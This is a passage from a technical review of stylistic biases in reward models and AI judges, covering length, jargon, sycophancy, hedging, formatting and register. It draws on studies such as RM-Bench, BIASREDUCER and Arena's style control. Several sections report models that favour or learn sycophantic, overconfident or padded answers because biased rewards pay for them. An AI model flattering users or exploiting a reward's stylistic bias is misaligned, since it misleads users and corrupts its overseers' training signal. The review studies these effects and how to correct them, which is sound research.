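In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this protocol to compare models with people on five properties: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily) and vagueness. For each property, they had GPT-4o produce 100 pairs of rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on a public dataset called Skywork, and three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

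On average, the reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The AI judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people split about evenly.

Jargon is the closest of the five to register. The researchers illustrate it by rewriting a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure as one that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Few doctors would write that to a patient, so people's dislike of it may not extend to milder formality such as "approximately one month".

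The models matched people best on structure. Both chose the version with lists about nine times in ten, and they conflicted in only 13% to 15% of pairs. That is not much better than the 19% we would expect from two judges who each picked lists 89.5% of the time without regard to the particular answer. So the agreement mostly reflects a general liking for lists, which is a shared stylistic bias that the reward models seem to have picked up. (The appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing lists should be. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used it as printed, both versions may have contained lists.)

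The jargon result looks worse under the same calculation. The models chose jargon 47.5% of the time and people chose it 20.9% of the time, so their choices would conflict in 49% of pairs if they were unrelated. The measured rate was above 50%. The reward models' scores apparently contained no information about which jargon rewrites people would accept.

Some of the conflict comes from disagreement among the human raters. The researchers report the average share of votes on the winning side, which can't fall below two-thirds when two of three raters agree. For length it was 71.9%, so only about 16% of the pairs had a unanimous vote. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time. The comparison is rough because raters could also call a tie, but the majority vote on many length pairs may have been close to chance, in which case no reward model could have matched it reliably.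 The figure for sycophancy was almost as low. Vagueness had the highest, at 85.7%, but the three raters for those pairs were the researchers themselves, who already regarded vagueness as a flaw.

### Whether the models amplify their training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 training pairs. When only one of the two responses contained a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They also correlated the amount of each property with the choice between the two rewrites. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. They conclude that reward models may turn subtle patterns in the data into much stronger preferences.

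A higher win rate in these tests does not prove that a reward model amplified a preference in its training data, because the win rate depends only on which version scores higher, not by how much. Under Bradley-Terry, a 54.4% preference for the jargon version corresponds to a score difference of 0.18. A reward model that learned exactly that difference and applied it to every pair would score the jargon version higher 100% of the time without amplifying anything. For the same reason, the rise from 65.5% in the training data to 89.5% in the test of lists does not prove amplification.

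The effect of a small lead depends on how developers use the scores. If they generate many responses and keep the highest-scoring one, a lead of 0.18 can decide between two equally good answers. In reinforcement learning, the effect depends on the size of the lead and on beta.

The reward models chose jargon 47.5% of the time in the test, compared with 54.4% in the training data. The bigger gap is between the training data and the people in the experiment, who chose jargon only 20.9% of the time. One likely explanation is that technical terms in ordinary responses often come with real expertise, while a rewrite adds only the terms. People noticed that the expertise was missing, but the reward models scored jargon much as before, as one would expect if they were relying on a spurious feature after the correlation had gone.

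The labels also don't all record human preferences. Skywork combines several datasets, and one of them, OffsetBias, includes rejected responses that a model wrote to look attractive while containing serious errors. Some of the 54.4% and 65.5% therefore reflects how researchers constructed the pairs rather than what raters liked.

### Training on pairs where the rewrite loses

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues started with training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted property. GPT-4o then added the property to the rejected response, and the reward model learned to score the original chosen response above this rewrite. With 500 to 1,000 such pairs per property, the average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

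| Property | Change in how often models chose the rewrite | Change in conflict with people | 95% interval for the change in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

(All figures in percentage points.)

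Conflict rose for structure and sycophancy, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. The reward models had chosen lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so making the models choose both less often moved them away from people's choices. With 100 pairs per property, neither the two rises nor the fall for length is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Training on pairs in which only the losing response has the unwanted style can cause overcorrection, as the comparison with tie training showed. Such pairs work best for a style that people actually dislike.

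### Verbose, hesitant and familiar-sounding answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including some of the best available, and tried to remove their biases without retraining them. For their length test they used school maths problems, where an answer can become longer and stay correct. A small Llama model wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one, each roughly 180 words long, and then expanded the correct one to about 480.

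An unbiased reward model should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is verbose or concise. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did much better when the correct solution was verbose. Several newer models did worse in that case, sometimes preferring a wrong answer to a longer correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

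The hesitation test comes closer to isolating style. It pairs "The answer is 12" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". All five reward models favoured the direct version even when the answer was wrong, and adding the hesitant opening to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. A hedge does give the reader some information about how far to trust the answer, but a reward model that penalises it regardless of correctness will teach a language model to sound sure of itself.

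The correction works on the reward model's internal state, a long vector $h$ from which the last layer computes the score. The researchers average this vector over hesitant answers and over direct ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction $p$ that stands for hesitation. They then remove the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

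The score is computed from $h'$, so changes in that direction no longer affect it. The method reduced the biases about length, hesitation and an option's position in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, was 70.1% before the corrections and 69.3% with all three applied.

Removing the models' internal direction for agreeing with the user failed to fix sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the five reward models could otherwise get right, they favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. The direction seems to overlap with signals that the models need.

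Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favor writing that resembles a particular language model's. They had ten language models assign a probability to each of 4,800 responses. A response counted as more like a model's own writing if that model gave it a higher probability than the other nine typically did. For each reward model, the correlation between this measure and the score averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Even a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in the ranking of scores. The researchers class this as another bias that a single direction can't remove. They didn't rewrite any responses for this test, so the correlation could partly reflect content, since models also differ in how much they know and what they mention.

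This result raises a problem for the rewriting tests. GPT-4o wrote both versions of every pair in *RATE* and in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. If a reward model adds the same bonus to all of GPT-4o's prose, the bonus cancels. But if it scores GPT-4o's formal prose well and a solicitor's badly, the tests only show how it scores GPT-4o's.

### Formality and warmth

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, come closest to testing register itself. They took 24 questions about values, such as whether family is important, and had GPT-4o write two opposing answers to each. They then had every answer rewritten in 16 styles, which varied in verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Four AI judges and two reward models chose between the versions.

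When given no information about the user, the six models tended to prefer answers that were longer, harder to read and "cold", a label that Ghate and colleagues treat as equivalent to formal. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, preferred concise answers. It is less clear how many models preferred confident answers. Ghate and colleagues attribute this preference specifically to GPT-4.1 Mini in their results section, but to five of the six models in their discussion.

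Nobody asked people to choose between the same versions, so the experiment can't show whether this lean towards formality is a bias or a preference that users share. The lean may also not hold elsewhere, because the 24 questions were on topics like God, abortion and national pride, which may call for a more reserved tone than practical questions such as how to freeze rice.

A second experiment gave the models a profile of the user's values and preferred style. In some pairs, one answer matched the values and the other matched the style, and the profile didn't indicate which mattered more. The models chose the answer with the matching style about two times in three, an average gap of 32.8 percentage points. The largest gap, 46.6 points, was for one of the reward models. The gap remained when the researchers shortened the profile to four statements about values and four about style, so the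 length of the profile wasn't the cause.

The differences in values and style may not have been equally large, however. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that the answer with the "wrong" values was sometimes only more neutral, whereas the style rewrites pushed each property to one extreme or the other. A clear difference in tone could easily outweigh a faint difference in opinion. A fairer test would first have people rate how far apart the two answers are in values and in style.

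### When the wrong answer has the better style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models' scores follow correctness or style. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave a correct explanation 4.48 points. It gave the same sentence 4.47 when "entanglement" wrongly replaced "superposition", and it gave a longer version of the wrong sentence 4.66.

The benchmark has a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,327 prompts, and each answer has three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt. Pairs count as easy when the correct answer has the richer style, normal when the styles match, and hard when the incorrect answer has the richer style. The reward model with the highest overall score was right on 89.0% of easy pairs, 74.7% of normal pairs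 and 46.6% of hard pairs, where guessing would average 50%.

A reward model that ignored style would score equally well on all three. SOLAR, in the same table, scored 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard ones, so it favoured short, plain answers. A good score on the hard pairs alone can therefore come from this bias.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to twelve biases in a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. For the stylistic biases, Gemini rewrote both responses in each human-labelled pair, removing the stylistic property being tested from the better response and adding it to the worse one. The researchers then measured the share of each model's correct judgements that became wrong. This ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge.

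These shares overstate the bias of the best models. Although 384 of Claude's correct judgements became wrong, 291 wrong ones became correct, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. Much of the change was therefore instability rather than bias. Most of Prometheus's flips were from correct to wrong, and its accuracy fell from 66.1% to 46.1%.

The size of the effect also depends on the kind of style. Two recent Skywork reward models reversed about 5% to 7% of their correct judgements when the worse answer became more assertive or emotional in tone, and 20% to 22% when it gained attractive formatting. Tone seems to have a modest influence on the better models, at least when one response is clearly superior. Pairs that differ only in style have no difference in quality to outweigh the influence of tone.

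Zhou and colleagues also trained judges on pairs where the losing response had the unwanted property. In one Llama reward model, the share of correct judgements that flipped fell from 31.2% to 9.3%. Its accuracy was 77.2% on the original pairs and 83.7% after the rewriting made the wrong answers more attractive. A model that only ignored style should not have become more accurate. The filter that removed unclear pairs after rewriting may explain part of the gain, but the model had probably also learned to penalize these styles, as one trained on the diamond emojis could have done.

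The most recent results come from *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026), which tested five open reward models on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, on JudgeBiasBench, and on pairs from Chatbot Arena where style conflicts with people's choice. The method finds a direction for each of several properties, such as length, confidence and emoji use, and reduces the weight that the reward model's last layer gives to it. For each new dataset, it picks the properties that influence the scores most.

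| Test | Average accuracy of the five models | Range | Average after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 44.6% to 60.0% | 60.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, style conflicts | 32.8% | 20.3% to 50.7% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 57.8% to 73.9% | 73.9% |

Two years after RM-Bench appeared, open reward models in common use still do little better than guessing when the wrong answer has the richer style. The five models tested have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the companies behind the leading chatbots don't release their reward models for testing. The most useful edits varied by reward model and dataset, which suggests that no single correction for style would work everywhere. Some of the gains may come from a new aversion to these styles.

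### From a biased score to a changed model

Training with a reward model that scores formal answers higher will not necessarily make a language model more formal. The language model may seldom write text that gets the higher score, the penalty for drifting from the starting model may limit the change, or other parts of the score may matter more. Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how the effects they measure carry over to a trained model.

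With DPO, researchers can test the trained model's implicit scores instead of a reward model's. *RM-Bench* compares the two on four preference datasets. DPO models chose the correct answer slightly more often than reward models trained on the same data, for example 62.1% against 60.1% on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. This held only when the scores included the starting model's probabilities. Without them, accuracy on Anthropic's data dropped to 54.4%, probably because the trained model's probabilities alone also reflect styles that were already probable under the starting model.

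The same paper offers some evidence that biased scores lead to biased models. It examines four reward models and the language models trained with them by reinforcement learning. The better a reward model did on hard chat pairs, the less its language model's results depended on length and formatting. Four cases are too few to establish a relationship, especially since the reward models were trained on different datasets, which could have affected the language models in other ways.

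*BIASREDUCER* provides a cleaner comparison because it changes only the reward. It trained two small language models by reinforcement learning, using the original and edited versions of one of the five reward models. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated their answers.

| Language model | Reward used in training | Quality (1 to 10) | Needless verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
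| Qwen3-4B | None (starting model) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting model) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The original reward made both models wordier and more sycophantic, and the edited one mostly prevented this without lowering quality. So a bias in the reward can carry over into a language model's writing. This reward model had the lowest accuracy of the five on both the RM-Bench and Chatbot Arena tests, so its effect may be larger than usual. The ratings also come from an AI judge that may have its own stylistic preferences, though the word counts don't depend on it. Nobody measured whether the answers had become more formal.

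## Length and formatting in preference data and in trained models

Researchers have traced length further than any other stylistic property, from the preference labels through the reward model to the trained model's output. They can use word count at every stage because a computer can calculate it for any text.

### From a small lean in the labels to longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets, then used the reward models to train seven-billion-parameter language models by reinforcement learning. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open questions. In Stack, the labels come from votes on a technical question-and-answer site. In RLCD, a language model was instructed to write good and bad replies, so the dataset has no human ratings.

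| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 and 230 | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, the researchers sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the reward before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, only 2% of the reward gain remained, but this figure is uncertain because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few groups contained answers from both models. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, WebGPT answers averaged 120 tokens and the share rose to 15%. The high figure for Stack may partly reflect a limit on length, since the starting model's answers were already close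 to it.

The longer response was labelled better in only 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model need not have exaggerated that preference for its scores to have a 0.72 correlation with length. It picked the right response in only 61.5% of WebGPT pairs, so it had learned little besides length, and length accounted for most of the variation in its scores. Singhal and colleagues also found that reward models gave the two responses similar scores in most training pairs. When a model strongly favoured one response, it was usually the longer one, even when the shorter one was labelled better.

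They then dropped the reward model and rewarded length alone:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $L$ is a target between 120 and 250. On WebGPT, the resulting model won 56% of comparisons with the starting model, while the model trained on the real reward won 58%. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. Language models judged these comparisons, and they may themselves be biased toward long answers.

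The judges must have liked something besides length in the answers of the model trained on length alone. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens on WebGPT and won only 48% of comparisons. The trained model's answers were shorter, averaging 118 tokens, but won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding, which left more description as the easier way to reach the target. Without the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens, but the win rate fell to 53%.

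An obvious remedy is to balance the data, so the researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at every size of length gap. This worked well on Stack, where the language model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and won 57% of comparisons with the model trained without balancing. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data did little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. This small drop could be due to correlation leakage, in which a feature gains weight even when winners and losers have it equally.

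### DPO and answers longer than any in the data

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO amplifies small length differences in its data, even though it has no separate reward model. In Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. In a set of Reddit summaries, the difference was 8%. After DPO on either dataset, Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. Smaller values of beta gave longer answers.

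On the Anthropic data, most of the growth in length came early. Within the first tenth of a pass through the data, answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same point, and afterwards only length and drift from the starting model kept rising. This fits the earlier argument that a preference that helps on many pairs at once should grow first.

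Park and colleagues attribute the problem to text unlike the training data. DPO's implicit score had little or no correlation with length on the training responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the score on the trained model's own answers. Part of that correlation comes from how the score is computed. The score adds up how much more probable training has made each token. Training made most of the tokens in the model's own answers more probable, so a longer answer tends to have a higher total even if the model has no bias toward length. The doubled answers are much better evidence of a length problem than this correlation.

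The DPO loss may also make outputs longer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length. Its corrected loss made outputs 10% to 40% shorter and improved their quality. If this argument is right, some of the extra length does not reflect any rater's preference.

### A penalty for each token

To control length, Park and colleagues subtract an amount $\alpha$ from the reward for every token. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before and ends in a slightly different loss:

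$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big] + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

The penalty has a plus sign so that, when the chosen response is longer, the length difference accounts for part of the label and the language model has less left to learn. Suppose 62% of raters choose the version of an answer that is 50 tokens longer, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. The length term contributes 0.5 and the logit of 62% is 0.49, so the model's odds hardly need to change. Ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the longer version by 134.

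The choice of $\alpha$ is therefore an assumption about how much length should account for the labels. If the raters chose the longer version because it contained a useful fact, the penalty removes the preference for that fact too.

With the penalty, answers stayed close to the starting model's lengths. The effect on the overall win rate was not statistically significant on either dataset, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers. Models with a small beta and a penalty wrote answers as long as those from unpenalised models with a beta of 0.5, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% for dialogue and 15% for summaries. They had also moved further from the starting model, so a developer can allow large changes without getting long answers, at least for one small model on two datasets.

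*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) later combined the same term with an estimate of the error in each label and another term that discourages text unlike the training data.

### When a longer answer contains more

Longer answers often tell the reader more. A user who asks about freezing rice may benefit from an extra sentence on reheating it safely, and a rater who prefers the answer that includes it isn't showing a stylistic bias. Singhal and colleagues accept that length can be a legitimate training goal.

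The tests that had reward models score verbose rewrites separate length from information by holding the content fixed. This measures a preference for padding. Answers in real data seldom differ by padding alone, so the tests provide little evidence about how much of the preference for longer answers in the labels comes from useful detail.

Another way to control for length is to compare answers of equal length, as Singhal and colleagues did with their groups and Park and colleagues did by matching models. This fails when the two models' answers barely overlap in length. Even at equal length, one model's answers may contain more information than the other's.

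The third way is regression. The analyst fits a model that predicts the judge's choice from the two systems and the difference in length, then calculates what the win rate would have been at equal lengths. The length-controlled score on AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model compares answers, works this way.

Using regression to control for length can correct too much. Suppose users care only about the number of useful facts in an answer, and every fact takes 20 tokens. Length then predicts their choices perfectly. A regression that includes length but not the number of facts will attribute the preference to length, and a system that wins by including more facts will lose its lead after the correction.

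### How Arena adjusts votes for style

The largest application of this regression is on Chatbot Arena. In August 2024 the research group behind it introduced "style control", which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. The ordinary ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model in which each language model has one score. Style control adds terms for the differences between the two answers:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

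The scores of the two language models are $s_A$ and $s_B$. The four $z$ terms measure differences in token length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages, and each $\gamma$ is the weight that the regression estimates for one of them. A difference in length enters as

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

before normalisation. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

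| What the regression controls for | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalisation makes one unit equal to one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an equally strong model's answer wins 56% of the time. One extra unit of lists raises the win rate by less than one percentage point.

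The weight on lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them. The weight on length might also shrink if the regression could include a measure of information. Each language model has its own score, which accounts for any general tendency of stronger models to write longer answers, but not for a model writing more on questions where it has more information to give. LMSYS acknowledges this kind of problem, citing step-by-step explanations, which can make an answer both longer and better.

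Small weights still moved some models a long way, because many had nearly equal scores.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | For formatting | For both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

(Models could share a rank.)

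GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked level with much larger ones, fell behind most of them. Their developers may have trained them towards a style that voters like, but the regression can't confirm this because it uses only data on votes.

The site, now called Arena, seems to use style control by default for text. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena returned to the plain Bradley-Terry model for ranking search assistants in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to the regression. It had begun turning some ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and in these the answer on the left had an advantage, as did models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The second advantage could be partly stylistic, if users like a reply in the same style as the earlier ones, but a model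 may also build better on answers like its own.

According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has also used reward models based on millions of its users' votes to rank models since July 2026. Without a similar correction, such a reward model would probably learn the voters' preference for longer responses along with their other preferences.

### Larger models and more data

A reward model might stop relying on length if it had enough data. The WebGPT set has fewer than 20,000 pairs. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from StackExchange, using the votes on each answer as labels.

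On held-out pairs, the models' choices followed length and formatting more closely than the human votes did. The gap tended to narrow as the models got larger and were trained on more data. Length mattered more than formatting for both the models' choices and the human votes, as on Arena.

Very early in training, the model picked the winner in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed about level while the second kept rising. If roughly 60% of the winning answers were longer, as in the Stack data that Singhal and colleagues used, the early model chose the longer answer about 66% of the time.

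As in the rewriting tests, a model can choose a style more consistently than people do without having a stronger preference for it, because it always chooses the response with the higher score, however small the difference.

This also helps to reconcile *WorldPM* with the theorem that more data does not remove a spurious weight. Suppose the style in the earlier example, which pairs an accuracy cue with a style, is length. The longer response is better in 70% of pairs, so length contributes 0.85 to the margin. If the model's accuracy cue is right in 65% of pairs, it contributes only 0.62, and the model always chooses the longer response. If the cue is right in 80% of pairs, it contributes 1.39 and determines every choice, so the model picks the longer response 62% of the time. By the measure in *WorldPM*, the second model relies on length far less. Yet both models give length a weight of 0.85,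 so they favour the longer response by the same margin when the content is equal.

The two results rest on different assumptions. The theorem assumes the model's cues are fixed and describes where training converges. Wang and colleagues trained for a single pass, so more data also meant more training, and a large network can develop better cues during training. Their finding is encouraging for pairs where one answer is clearly better, but we can't infer from it whether scale weakens the preference when the answers differ only in style.

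As training went on, the models relied less on style, but they also stopped getting better at predicting votes from Chatbot Arena and labels from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that these labels favour style. Applying Arena's style control did change the results considerably, but it made almost no difference for HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed written guidelines. A preference model that has learned to discount length can thus look worse on a test whose labels favour longer responses.

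### Correcting length can change something else

Most of these remedies target length alone, but reward models respond to several correlated, partly informative properties, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that after a correction makes one of these properties less rewarding, training can still raise the score through the others.

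In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted up to 8 points of reward per hundred tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
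| Accuracy on trivia questions with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Neither accuracy on multiple-choice questions nor the model's tendency to give in to users changed by a statistically significant amount. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the shift in both.

The proposed mechanism is plausible because an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but" takes up tokens and reward models already score hesitant answers lower, so a length penalty further favours dropping it. The fall in accuracy is harder to explain this way, because it is large compared with the 0.04 rise in stated confidence. A simpler possibility is that the penalty cut useful working or detail before the answer, which would lower accuracy more on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones. The experiment shows that penalising length changed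 confidence and accuracy, but not that the change in confidence made the answers worse.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove a limit on how developers can check a correction. If developers score a fixed set of responses with the reward model before and after the correction, they cannot tell from any statistic of that set whether the correction succeeded, shifted the bias or overcorrected, even if they know the true quality of every response. The proof keeps the test set and both versions of the reward fixed and varies only the starting language model. Outcomes differ between starting models because the responses they write after training are not in the test set. Developers can resolve the ambiguity by checking the trained models' own responses, provided they measure quality and every other property that might have changed.

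One test applied an existing length correction to five reward models. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but this figure pools answers to different prompts, while training and selection compare answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newest reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them the new correlation was stronger than the original one. On school maths problems, all five still favoured longer answers. Using the corrected scores to pick the best of several solutions lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model.

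A survey of 30 published works on correcting such biases found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting. Twelve others reported better output but didn't track a stated list of other properties. None of the 30 measured how confident the model's own responses were after a correction.

The standard is hard to meet, since a developer can always have left some property off the list. Some evidence also suggests that substitution is avoidable. In the *BIASREDUCER* runs described earlier, editing the reward reduced both wordiness and sycophancy, though nobody reported the models' confidence. That method adjusts several properties together, which may be why it did better than a penalty on length alone.

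### From length to register

Length is a convenient stand-in for other stylistic preferences, but it differs from register in ways that affect almost every result above. Adding a fact to an answer makes it longer but not necessarily more formal. Some of the bias towards length in the labels therefore reflects content, and a bias towards formality would probably reflect it less. DPO's implicit score is a sum over tokens, so length enters the training objective directly, whereas tone does not. The doubling of answer length found by Park and colleagues therefore can't be used to predict how formal a model would become from an equally small bias towards formality in its labels.

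Arena's data allow a rough comparison between length and tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) extended style control to tone, using Google's Gemini to sort the chatbots' side of each conversation into one of five tones. Length had a weight of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. Emojis had almost no effect. In raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure also reflects which models write cheerfully and how long their answers are.

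The small weights may understate how much people care about tone. Software counts tokens exactly, whereas Gemini gave a whole conversation one label, and errors in such labels pull the estimated weight towards zero. The effect of tone also depends more on the request. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who asked the chatbot to make fun of them. When a tone helps on some prompts and hurts on others, its average weight can be close to zero even if voters notice it every time.

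Correcting for length can change a model's register, because contractions and dropped connectives make casual text shorter. The formal rice answer has 24 words and the casual one has 21. If each word counts as one token, a penalty of 0.01 per token at a beta of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the casual answer by about 1.35, even if every rater is indifferent between the two. With the penalty of 0.05 that Park and colleagues used for some of their summaries, the factor is about 4.5.

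## Training runs that control how the paired responses differ

The most direct way to find out what a model learns from a stylistic difference is to control that difference in the pairs, train the model on them and examine it afterwards. Tie training does this with labels balanced so that style does not predict which response wins. Other experiments keep the labels one-sided and vary what separates the winner from the loser, which can be a round of edits, the model that wrote the response, bold text, or the country of the person who chose.

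### Revising a response instead of comparing two

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that models learn best from pairs whose responses differ only in relevant ways. If the responses differ in ten ways, the label doesn't show which difference made the preferred one better. Their method, CLAIR, has a stronger model revise a response from the model in training, then uses the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three and mostly keeps the answer's outline.

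To test the idea, they built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. One contained the CLAIR revisions. In two others, an AI judge picked the better of two responses, which came from Llama itself in one dataset and from other models in the other. In the last, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the winning answer from scratch, so the winners came from the same strong model as the revisions but shared less of their wording with the losers.

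They also compared DPO with losses of their own. One of these, APO-zero, is

$$-\,\sigma\big(\beta\,h(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\,h(x,y_l)\big)$$

It separately raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, while DPO only widens the gap between them. The table shows the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, for the best of 18 checkpoints in each run.

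| How the pairs were made | DPO | APO-zero | Fine-tuning on the chosen responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge compares other models' responses | +1.10 | +0.80 | −1.95 |
| Judge compares Llama's own responses | +4.00 | +4.65 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo revises Llama's response | +0.55 | +7.65 | +0.95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo writes a new response | −5.00 | −1.70 | +2.45 |

The last row is the most informative about style. GPT-4 Turbo's answers were good enough that fine-tuning on them alone helped, but when DPO contrasted them with Llama's answers, the score fell by five points even at the best checkpoint. The model probably learned whatever separates GPT-4 Turbo's prose from Llama's, and most of that doesn't help answer questions.

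The case for revisions is weaker when other results are considered alongside the 7.65 points. With ordinary DPO, revisions did much worse than judged pairs of Llama's own responses. On a later version of the test, the best score was 5.95 for revisions and 5.35 for judged pairs, although revisions had a clearer lead in the average over all checkpoints (4.39 against 3.06). Judged pairs did better on AlpacaEval. DPO's poor result with revisions may come from likelihood displacement, a fall in the chosen response's probability that APO-zero directly discourages.

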